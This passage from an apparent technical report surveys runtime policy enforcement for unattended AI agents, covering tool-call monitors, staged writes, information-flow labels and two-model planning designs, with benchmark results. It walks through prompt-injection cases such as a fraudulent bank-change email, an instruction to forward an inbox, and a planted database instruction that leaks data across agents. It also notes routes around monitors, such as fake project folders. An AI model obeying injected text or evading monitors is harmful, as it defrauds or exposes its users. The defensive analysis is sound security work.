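5. The agent receives either the tool's result or a message explaining the refusal, and carries on.

The tool call is a convenient place to check an action because it has a fixed structure. A monitor can compare an account number with a record, but would struggle to judge the reasoning that led the model to choose that number. *Authorization Architectures* also requires permission for each tool call, so a broad credential issued at the start isn't enough. It lists enforcement during the run among the main problems that nobody has fully solved.

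Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentPolicyForge* that putting the same rules in the agent's prompt, instead of using a monitor, doesn't reliably prevent violations. They trained a separate guard model to check tool calls against a policy, and it cut successful attacks by 40–44% compared with prompting alone. A guard model can still misjudge a call, so the designs below mostly leave the final decision to fixed rules.

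### Two invoices and one policy

A short policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Proposed call | Condition | If the call doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox or supplier records | None | |
| Prepare a payment | The account matches the supplier's record, and the amount is at most £5,000 | Block a wrong account; hold a larger amount for the finance manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never allowed | Block |
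| Reply to a supplier | One reply per invoice, to the address on record | Replace a wrong address; block a second reply |
| Anything else | Never allowed | Block |

Suppose supplier 212 sends an ordinary invoice for £1,840. The agent looks up the supplier, prepares a payment to the account on file and sends a short acknowledgement. The monitor allows all three calls, and nobody has to do anything.

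The next email also carries supplier 212's name, with an invoice for £4,700 and a claim that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The model treats the email as genuine and proposes changing the supplier's record, which the monitor blocks. The model then proposes paying the new account directly, and the monitor blocks that too, because the account doesn't match the record. When the agent replies with a request for help, the monitor replaces the fraudster's address with the one on file, so the real supplier learns that somebody is using its name.

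The agent might still prepare a payment of £4,700 to the old account, and the policy would allow it. The real supplier would then receive money it isn't owed, but the company can probably correct that mistake.

The monitor has to get its facts from somewhere other than the agent. It should read the account number directly from the supplier's record. It should also identify the invoice from the email that started the run, because otherwise the model could send a second reply by labelling it as part of another invoice.

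The policy also has two gaps that are easy to close once someone has thought of them. It would allow payment for goods that never arrived unless it also required a matching delivery record. An agent could also split a £9,000 invoice into two payments of £4,500 unless the cap applies to the whole invoice.

### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value or a text pattern. The monitor applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can end the run or ask the user, but by default it tells the agent why and suggests trying something else.

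Progent is meant for assistants whose tasks vary too much for anyone to write every policy by hand. A language model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted on Slack, so the model proposes permitting the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose permitting a tool for that too.

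Both requests for more power come from text in an email, and no simple test separates the honest one from the attack. But software can tell whether an update adds any power. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so that everything it allows was already allowed. Otherwise it is an expansion. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison for every tool. Narrowings take effect immediately, and expansions wait for approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever the model has read.

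The main tests used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions, and the researchers approved all of these automatically to imitate a careless user. No attack succeeded when someone with good security awareness reviewed the policies, but people who approve 97% of prompts are closer to the careless user.

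An unattended run has nobody to approve an expansion, so the sensible setting is to refuse every expansion. That setting had the lowest attack rate of the automatic ones, but it would also have stopped the agent from posting the Slack summary, which needed tools outside the first policy. This is less of a problem for the invoice agent because its task hardly changes, so a person can write one policy and leave it alone.

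Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that told the policy-writing model to permit the tools the attacker needed, but these raised the success rate only slightly. There is little outside evidence. *guardscope* (2026) reports only one published study that adapted its attacks to a monitor of this kind. That study used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held.

### AgentSpec: rules on events

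*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) ties each rule to an event, with a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the run, carry out a set action or make the model reconsider. An event can also be a change in the surroundings, such as another car coming within ten metres of a self-driving one.

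AgentSpec allows an action if no rule applies to it, while Progent blocks it by default. This difference matters a lot when nobody is watching. A company using AgentSpec has to list the dangerous actions, and any it forgets will be allowed. If it uses Progent, it has to list the actions the job requires, and forgetting one stops the work, which people tend to notice.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 requests for risky code in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those runs. In two categories, which accounted for 58 runs, the code did not contain the fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged about 91% of runs. The researchers inspected the flagged runs and let 58 of them through as harmless, so roughly one alarm in six was false.

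They also tested household robot tasks from SafeAgentBench, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules on, the agent completed none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In both tests the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were about to test. The results show that rules stop dangers somebody has described, but give less evidence about dangers nobody thought of. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, which is negligible for a coding task that takes 25 seconds.

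### AIRGuard: outside content may inform but not authorise

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor based on where the authority for an action comes from. A document, web page or tool result may inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or someone's explicit consent can authorise a side effect. For example, an agent that correctly copies a bank account number from an invoice may still lack the authority to pay money into that account.

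For each call, AIRGuard identifies the operation, its target, its expected effect and the content that most directly led to it. It compares these with a grant of authority, which has an issuer, a scope and an expiry, and ignores any grant issued by a web page or a tool's output. It also estimates the risk of sensitive actions and responds more strictly when the risk is high, but a low estimate can't permit something that nobody authorised. Besides allowing or blocking a call, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect a script or run it in a sandbox. It also keeps a log of the run, so it can react when an agent reads a secret and then contacts an outside server.

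In one test, an agent had to package an add-on using a script supplied with it. The script secretly removed safety instructions from a configuration file. Two competing defences let the script run because running it looked like part of the task. AIRGuard blocked it because the agent had no authority to run programs, but this also prevented the agent from finishing the packaging.

Qin and colleagues also compared a policy in the prompt with the same policy in a monitor. On DTAP-150, a set of business and software tasks, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 22% of the time with no defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the full monitor. But the monitor reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 86% to 75%, while the prompt didn't reduce it.

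AIRGuard isn't fully mechanical, since it has to assess risk and work out what led to a call. On AgentTrap, which tests malicious add-ons, 17 of the 182 attacks on two GPT models succeeded despite AIRGuard. In 11 of those, it failed to identify the decisive action as part of an attack.

### How much the numbers prove

| System and benchmark | Attacks or hazards that succeeded, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
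|---|---|---|
| Progent (2025), AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent (2025), ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| AgentSpec (2025), RedCode-Exec | Over 90% of unsafe runs stopped | Not measured |
| AgentSpec (2025), SafeAgentBench | Up to 79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| AIRGuard (2026), AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AIRGuard (2026), DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |

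The systems can't be ranked from these rows because the tasks, attacks and models all differ. Only the AIRGuard results are recent, and newer Claude models have come out since. Progent's main results come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was much easier to attack than later models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. As models get better at resisting injected text, a monitor has fewer attacks to stop, though it still catches the agent's own mistakes.

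The choice of tests may make the defences look more effective than they are. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) observes that researchers usually propose an enforcement system together with its own benchmark. Progent used existing benchmarks, but Haomin Zhuang, a joint first author of *AIRGuard*, also led the work on AgentTrap. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* also tested some checks of its own on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect.

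The loss of harmless work may matter more to a business than the attack rate. AIRGuard's worst result in the table is an 18-percentage-point drop in completed tasks. If the invoice agent had the same drop, a person would have to handle 36 of its 200 daily invoices. A policy written for one narrow job should do better, but a company would have to measure it.

### GitHub's staged writes

A monitor that judges each call as it arrives can't take into account what the agent will do next. GitHub's Agentic Workflows avoid this by collecting all the agent's proposed changes and checking them after the agent has stopped. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the design assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has.

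A run goes through these stages:

1. The author of the workflow lists the kinds of change the agent may request and a maximum for each, such as three new issues. GitHub's compiler turns this into separate jobs with separate permissions.
2. The agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the machine, and can read the project but not change it. The container has no passwords or keys. A proxy outside it adds the key for the language model, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can reach.
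3. To open an issue, the agent calls a tool named create_issue. The tool checks the format, adds the request to a file and reports success, although nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
4. When the agent has finished, GitHub's storage passes the file to a second job, which has permission to write but no contact with the agent.
5. The second job checks the requests and carries out those that pass.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets a fixed order for the checks. The second job validates the format, counts the requests, cleans the text, removes links to unapproved websites and confirms that the agent may write to the project it named. It then fills in references to issues that didn't exist when the agent wrote the request. It makes changes only after completing all these steps.

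If the agent asks to create four issues and the maximum is three, the job rejects all four. A monitor that checked each call separately would already have let the first three through, even if the excess requests were the first sign of an attack. For other faults, the job drops only the faulty request.

The author's settings also determine where changes go. By default, a comment goes to the issue or code change that started the run, and the agent can't redirect it unless the author has allowed any target. The agent can't make changes in other projects unless the author lists them by exact name. GitHub has a preview setting, called "staged mode", in which the second job only reports what it would have done. An author could use it to try out a new workflow for a few weeks.

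Many of the vulnerable GitHub workflows described earlier lacked such checks. The invoice agent could also use GitHub's arrangement. It would write proposed payments to a list overnight, and a separate program with access to the accounts would check each one. If one invoice had produced two payments, the program could refuse both.

The main drawback is that the agent never sees the result of its changes. That is fine for a comment or a draft payment, but not for a task whose next step depends on the result of the previous one. GitHub's placeholders handle only simple cases, such as referring to an issue the agent has just requested.

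The second job can also be fooled. An agent can write files in its own workspace, so it might plant a folder that claims to be a copy of a different project and get the software with write access to publish from it. GitHub counters this by consulting a list of genuine copies first and by checking the target against the author's settings, but acknowledges that some risk remains. It also accepts that an agent can write something plausible and inappropriate within its limits. The specification sets out requirements and gives no attack rates, so the case for staged writes rests mainly on the logic of the design. (GitHub separately filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it, which is a rule about information, not actions.)

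### Rules that no monitor can enforce

A monitor that works by watching a run and stopping it cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules where any run that breaks the rule does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation.

"Never pay an account that isn't on record" is a rule of this kind, because the violation happens with the payment. "Pay every valid invoice" isn't, because an unpaid invoice might still be paid later. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

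A deadline makes it clear when a rule has been broken, but a monitor still can't prevent the violation by halting the agent. If the rule is "Pay within 30 days" and the monitor halts the agent before it pays, the deadline will still pass.

Rules about secrets fail for another reason. Suppose the company doesn't want its replies to reveal what it pays other suppliers. A reply reveals a price if the agent would have written something different had the price been different, but a monitor records only the run that happened. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every reply after the agent has opened the price list, but that would also block replies that reveal nothing.

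The limits are less restrictive in practice than they sound. Later researchers proved that a monitor able to insert actions as well as stop them can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class. A company can also use ordinary software for what the monitor can't do. For example, a daily report of invoices unpaid after 20 days gives somebody time to act, though it doesn't guarantee payment.

Schneider's result also shows why attack success rates should be reported with a second measure, such as the share of legitimate tasks that still get completed. A monitor that blocks every action violates no safety property and would score 0% on every benchmark in the table.

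Many practical rules depend on the order of events, and a monitor can enforce them if it records enough about earlier events. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the agent has read a file, and it blocks messages once the agent has. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the defences in use mostly apply rules to single calls, and tests rules about whole sequences on recorded runs. Using recorded runs makes comparisons fair, but a recorded agent can't try another route after a refusal. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can also trace an event back through a chain of earlier ones, including events in other agents' runs.

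### One name, many effects

A rule refers to an action by name, and that name may cover far more than the rule's author had in mind. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one, including those deep in the system.

Claude Code users run into this when they write permission rules. A user tired of approving each Python script can allow every command that starts with "python". The rule covers a single program, but a Python script can delete files, contact any server or start any other program. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules that allowed a whole interpreter (a program that runs code written in a language such as Python), and another 5% allowed any shell command. The share of users with hand-written rules for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

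Anthropic's remedy is to ignore these rules in auto mode, so the commands go to the automated reviewer. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Using a model's judgement is better than using a fixed rule that allows everything, but it brings back the reviewer's error rates.

For an unattended agent with a narrow job, it is better to leave out general-purpose tools. The invoice agent needs a tool that can only prepare payments, not a shell or an interpreter, because the tool's name then describes almost exactly what it does.

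Even a narrow tool can do more than its description suggests, particularly if another company wrote it. In Progent's tests on ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of harmless tools. The researchers doubted that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) proposes examining each tool before an agent may use it. The system reads the tool's description, records its requests to the operating system, runs it in a mock environment and, as a last step, can analyse its source code. It turns the findings into facts that rules can use, such as "this tool contacts the network". Using everything except the source code, it classified 88% of 16 tools correctly. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led it to block more harmless tools. The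 test was small, and half the tools were malicious versions the researchers had prepared, so the figure may not hold for a real catalogue.

### Paths around the monitor

A monitor has no effect on actions that don't pass through it, just as Railway's delay didn't cover deletions through the API. Progent has a "proxy" version that companies can add without changing the agent's code, but it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Another version covers those tools but requires a few code changes. AIRGuard can't control side effects hidden inside another company's tool server, or code that the agent writes and runs unmonitored.

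Agents that work through a screen, such as Microsoft's invoice agent, are harder still to write rules for. A monitor may detect only clicks and typing, with no call named "prepare payment" to attach a rule to. Progent doesn't handle these agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that future rules could limit which part of the screen an agent may click, but such a rule would presumably fail if the window moved.

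One response is to close the other routes. GitHub's container does this by giving the agent no credentials and a restricted network, so an agent that bypassed the tools would still have little to use. A company can also put the rule in the system that makes the change. If the accounting software blocks payments to accounts that aren't on record, the rule applies whether the request came from a tool call, a click or a script. This is the more reliable place for the few rules that matter most, though the accounting software usually has no information about which email led to the payment.

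The agent also must not be able to edit the rules. Schneider lists this among the conditions for any monitor, which must also see every relevant step and be able to stop the program. GitHub computes a fingerprint of the workflow's settings when it compiles them and checks the fingerprint before the run, so the workflow stops if the settings have changed in between. Someone who can change the project's source files can still rewrite the workflow and recompile it, and GitHub recommends requiring a second person to review such changes.

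### The work of writing rules

Progent guarantees that no call outside the policy will go through, but if the policy is wrong, the monitor will enforce the mistake just as reliably. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism and describes hand-written policies as error-prone even with Progent's tools for finding type errors and overlapping conditions.

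The policies also take time to write. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on a rival system, set out to test Progent on seven agents, but published policies existed for only four. Policies for the other three had to be written by hand, and lists of permitted and forbidden values had to be built from each agent's data. A business would face the same work for every new agent, and again whenever a tool changed.

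A few rules can handle many cases when the dangers are similar. AgentSpec's 25 rules for code covered 750 test cases, and one rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 household accidents. But the researchers knew the categories of danger in advance.

Language models can draft rules, with mixed results. In tests from 2025, rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky code. Some rules covered only the examples in the prompt, so one meant to protect sensitive system files missed similar files that the prompt hadn't named. Others were too broad. When asked to prevent a robot from causing harmful spills, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Newer models would probably do better, but a person still has to check whether the rule matches what the company wants.

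Progent lets a company's security staff write a few fixed rules for all agents and lets each department add its own. A department's rules can restrict an agent further but can't allow anything that the fixed rules forbid. The company's ban on changing bank details would therefore still apply if the accounts department wrote a careless policy.

Rules are much more practical for an agent that does the same job 200 times a day than for a general assistant. The invoice policy fits in a five-row table, and its mistakes show up quickly because suppliers complain when they aren't paid. Some complaints will come from suppliers that really have changed banks. The monitor can't distinguish these suppliers from fraudsters, so an employee has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had and update the record by hand.

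## Can rules follow the data instead?

A monitor on tool calls can stop a payment only if the payment passes through it. With data-centric enforcement, a company could instead attach its rules to the information, so that suppliers' bank details may not leave the accounts department and text from outsiders may not change them. This suits unattended runs because the same rules apply whether an email, a timer or an employee started the run, and whether the agent sends a message or writes to a shared folder. The company doesn't have to predict the agent's route, but it does have to know what its data is, and every system that handles the data has to apply the rules.

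### From scanning content to tracking it

The most familiar data rules are those in data loss prevention (DLP) products, which detect sensitive content and block its use or transfer. A DLP product might scan outgoing email for text that looks like a bank account number. It would catch a number the agent had copied, but might miss one the agent had written out in words. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) warns that filters of this kind remain vulnerable to paraphrase, and language models paraphrase constantly, even when they aren't trying to hide anything.

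Scanning also misses harm that doesn't depend on secret content. A fraudster's email naming a new bank account contains nothing confidential, but it is dangerous if the agent acts on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from content.

If a file has a label, software doesn't have to recognise what is in it. Somebody labels a contract "Confidential", and software checks the label before it opens or sends the file. DLP products can use these labels too. But the label is attached to the file, so if an agent reads the contract and describes it in a new email, the email may have no label.

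Some rules limit what data may be used for, as data protection law does. A company might allow its staff to use a supplier's bank details to pay the supplier but not to judge its creditworthiness. Software can rarely distinguish these uses, because both begin with the same look-up. The distinction is a little easier to enforce in unattended workflows, because someone set each one's purpose beforehand. The company can give the invoice workflow access to the bank details and deny it to the credit-scoring workflow.

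Information-flow control deals with the copied contract. It carries labels from inputs to outputs, so whatever the agent writes after reading the contract is also labeled confidential. It checks these labels whenever data moves.

### Denning's lattice

Access controls in the 1970s limited who could open a file but mostly didn't limit where the information went afterwards. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) gave every file, variable and user a security class and added two rules. Under the first, a value made from data of classes A and B has the combined class A ⊕ B. Under the second, that value may go to a destination of class C only if A ⊕ B → C, where → means "may flow to".

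The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class at least as strict as both. If the only classes are "public" and "secret", data made from both is "secret". Classes can also be sets of categories, such as the medical, financial and criminal records in Denning's example. There, anything made from someone's medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

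Denning showed that, with this structure, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure. Software can therefore check each transfer by its labels alone, without the log of earlier events that many action rules need.

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied the lattice to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, labels data for both secrecy and trust. Data combined from two sources takes the stricter secrecy label and the lower trust label. A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, and then only people on both lists may read the combined data. If the accounts team and supplier 212 may read one contract, and the accounts team and supplier 305 may read another, only the accounts team may read a comparison of the two.

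For the invoice agent, suppose the supplier's record accepts only trusted data and the reply accepts only public data:

| Data | Label | May it change the supplier's record? | May it go into the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's email | Public, untrusted | No | Yes |
| The supplier's bank record | Secret, trusted | Yes | No |
| A summary of both | Secret, untrusted | No | No |
| The company's standard acknowledgement | Public, trusted | Yes | Yes |

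The rules stop the email from changing the bank details, however convincing it is, and keep those details out of the reply, however the agent words them. The rules do this without anyone having to list the tools involved.

But the same labels, applied crudely, would stop the company from paying anyone, because the amount due comes from an untrusted email. FIDES can set a separate rule for each argument of a tool call, so the company could require a trusted account number but accept an amount of up to £5,000 from the email.

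Whether the account number is trusted depends on how the agent looks up the supplier. If it uses a number typed in the email, the sender has influenced which record comes back, so FIDES would mark the result as untrusted even though the record itself is sound. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. If the agent looks up the supplier by that authenticated address, the account number stays trusted.

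Denning also described a leak that is harder to track. A program might run the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at some other value. Anyone who sees b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. Similarly, the invoice agent's replies could contain no figures and still reveal what the company pays other suppliers.

FIDES does not stop such implicit flows. Costa and colleagues accept the leak because a rule strict enough to prevent it would block too much useful work.

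### Keeping the planner away from the email

Software can't tell precisely which of a model's inputs shaped its answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so everything an agent writes gets the strictest label on anything it has read. An ordinary agent that opens one supplier's email is then no longer trusted enough to prepare a payment.

FIDES and another 2025 system, CaMeL, avoid this by dividing the work between two models, a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor to CaMeL, describes how the original works. Applied to an invoice, it would go like this:

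1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the invoice number and amount. It has no tools.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

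An instruction hidden in the email could make the quarantined model extract the wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

CaMeL fixes its plan before reading the email, which makes it awkward for tasks where the next step depends on what the email contains. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides only the data that would change its label. It can look inside a variable, but doing so restricts its later actions.

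The planner can also send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent has to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner receives only a "yes" or "no" from the quarantined model. A company may decide that this answer is safe to act on, since a single yes or no is unlikely to contain a working attack.

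Zhou and Zhang point out that a one-word answer can still authorise a great deal. If the question is whether a draft has approval for external release, a false "yes" could send confidential data out of the organisation. It would be equally bad to rely on an email to settle whether a supplier has changed banks. The source needs the authority to decide the matter, however short its answer is.

Both systems assume that a user has typed a trusted request. In an unattended run, the saved instructions must serve as that request, and the email that triggered the run must go straight into a variable. A workflow that pastes the incoming text into the prompt, as OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex did, loses the protection before the first step.

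### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent also used. With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent. With label checks, none succeeded against any agent they tested. The number of ordinary tasks completed also fell:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
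| Simple agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zero is less impressive than it looks. AgentDojo's data has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched those attacks perfectly, but a company doesn't have a list of the fields that future attacks will use.

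In banking, FIDES recovered only some of the tasks that label checks had blocked. Many of these tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a payment, and label checks exist to prevent that. The invoice agent should do better on routine work because the steps are the same for every invoice. An unusual email that needs different handling would probably have to wait for a person.

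Correct labels also don't ensure sensible decisions. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. All the labels were correct, but FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions, so the model classified a payment as suspicious because it was large, without reading what it was for, and changed the password.

CaMeL's results depend a lot on who ran the test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, tested an adapted version in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance, because its planner has to know the format of every tool's output before seeing any.

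Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, supplied those formats and used newer models. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The reduction seems to shrink as models get better at writing plans.

The measured benefit of protection is also smaller for newer models. In attack tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the older GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1% of attacks without protection, Fable 5 for 1.5% and GPT-5.5 for none of 949. They caution against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since an attacker who adapts to the model may succeed where a fixed set of test attacks failed. For an agent that strangers can email every night, a limit that holds whatever the model does is still worth some lost work, particularly where a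 mistake would be serious.

### When a summary becomes an instruction

A label can be correct inside each agent but get lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, all running CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and asked a notification agent to send the summary.

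The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The instruction didn't affect the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step to send an email to the outside address.

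The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries the instruction ("send the attached summary to Julie") and may not include anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries the data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving planner. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The tests used no rules about who could read the data, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the agents' steps. Ilia Shumailov is an author of both this paper and CaMeL, so the evaluation isn't fully independent.

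Labels can also disappear when restrictions pass from one system to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy limits both the content and the recipient, but the credential the system issues grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still let the agent send the message to Bob, because the credential doesn't specify a recipient.

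They add that a summary may mix facts with an approval, so nobody can later tell who approved what. They suggest linking each statement in the summary to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence. If the invoice agent summarised an email as "new bank details confirmed", the link would show that only the sender had confirmed them.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which hold an agent's proposed changes for checking, also filter what the agent may read. The filter sorts each item by who wrote it and whether a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, has accepted it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains why the filter doesn't go by wording. Attackers rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields, and a filter strict enough to catch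 them all would remove too much legitimate text.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes already merged into the project's main version, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private project |
| Unapproved | Items from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Items from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
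| Blocked | Items from users the project has blocked |

Each workflow's author sets a minimum level. When the agent requests a list of issues, a gateway removes every item below that level before the model receives the list, and logs each removed item's author and the reason for removal. An agent that rewrites code might read only merged material, while one that sorts bug reports might accept unapproved items. An agent that looks for spam has to read everything, so GitHub advises against applying its output without review.

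If the author sets no minimum, public projects use "approved". Private projects have no filter by default.

Maintainers can make exceptions by listing trusted users or by attaching an approval label to a single issue. With an optional setting, a maintainer's thumbs-up also counts as approval. A refusal label reduces an item to the level "none" and overrides any approval, and nothing can promote an item from a blocked user. An issue's author can edit it after it is endorsed, so unless the software withdraws the endorsement, it may cover text the maintainer never reviewed.

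The filter is simpler than FIDES because the agent never reads the excluded text, so nobody has to track its influence. But some workflows exist to read that text. Under the default for public projects, the filter would hide most strangers' reports from OpenAI's workflow for labelling bug reports. If a maintainer had to read and endorse each report first, the agent would save little work.

The "approved" level can also be too broad. Everything in a private project qualifies, which would include customers' emails if another program files them there as issues. GitHub Next also acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as approved.

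The filter covers only half of the lattice and leaves out secrecy. GitHub labels data from private projects and tracks where it goes, but GitHub Next says it does not yet stop that data from reaching an unauthorised destination. GitHub's reference page for the filter also lists no secrecy setting.

In July, the security company Noma disclosed an attack called GitLost, in which an outsider could extract data from private projects by posting one crafted issue in a public one, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the tested workflow was misconfigured and that the agent published what it had read. An enforced secrecy label would have blocked publication even after the attack had manipulated the agent.

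Until GitHub enforces secrecy, a company can limit which projects an agent may read. By default, the filter allows the agent to read every project its credential can access, so a workflow that handles issues in a public project should list only that project in the filter.

### The emails Copilot was supposed to skip

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. A company can create a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes anything with a chosen sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". In early 2026, Copilot summarised confidential emails despite such rules.

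According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January. In its 3 February advisory, CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. On 10 February Microsoft reported that it was rolling out a fix to customers, and it expected to finish by 24 February.

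The labels were present and the rule was correct, but the software didn't apply it to two folders. Office365ITPros observes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been easy. It also asks whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. A company that tested its rule once, on the inbox, would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

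Microsoft replied that nobody had seen anything they weren't already authorised to see (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). That is a fair answer to the fear that employees could read each other's mail, since the messages were in the user's own folders. But Copilot still broke the rule, which limited what the AI could process, not who could open the messages.

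Each user had asked Copilot a question, so the fault didn't involve an unattended run. But the users hadn't chosen which emails Copilot would draw on. Someone who asked about a project may not have known that the answer would use a confidential draft. A data rule is supposed to cover this part of the process, which the user doesn't control. The same fault would be more serious in an agent that answers outsiders' emails, since the summary could go to someone who was never allowed to read the original.

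Even when the rule works, it reveals a little information. Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose it. That reply is harmless when the user wrote the email, but an agent that gave it to a stranger would confirm that the project existed, which is the kind of implicit flow that Denning described.

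### Data and tools without labels

Copilot's rule protects only documents and emails that a person or program has labelled. In most companies, much of the data has no label. If the rules treat unlabelled data as public and trusted, they miss anything secret or untrusted that nobody has labelled. But agents can do hardly anything if all unlabelled data counts as secret and untrusted.

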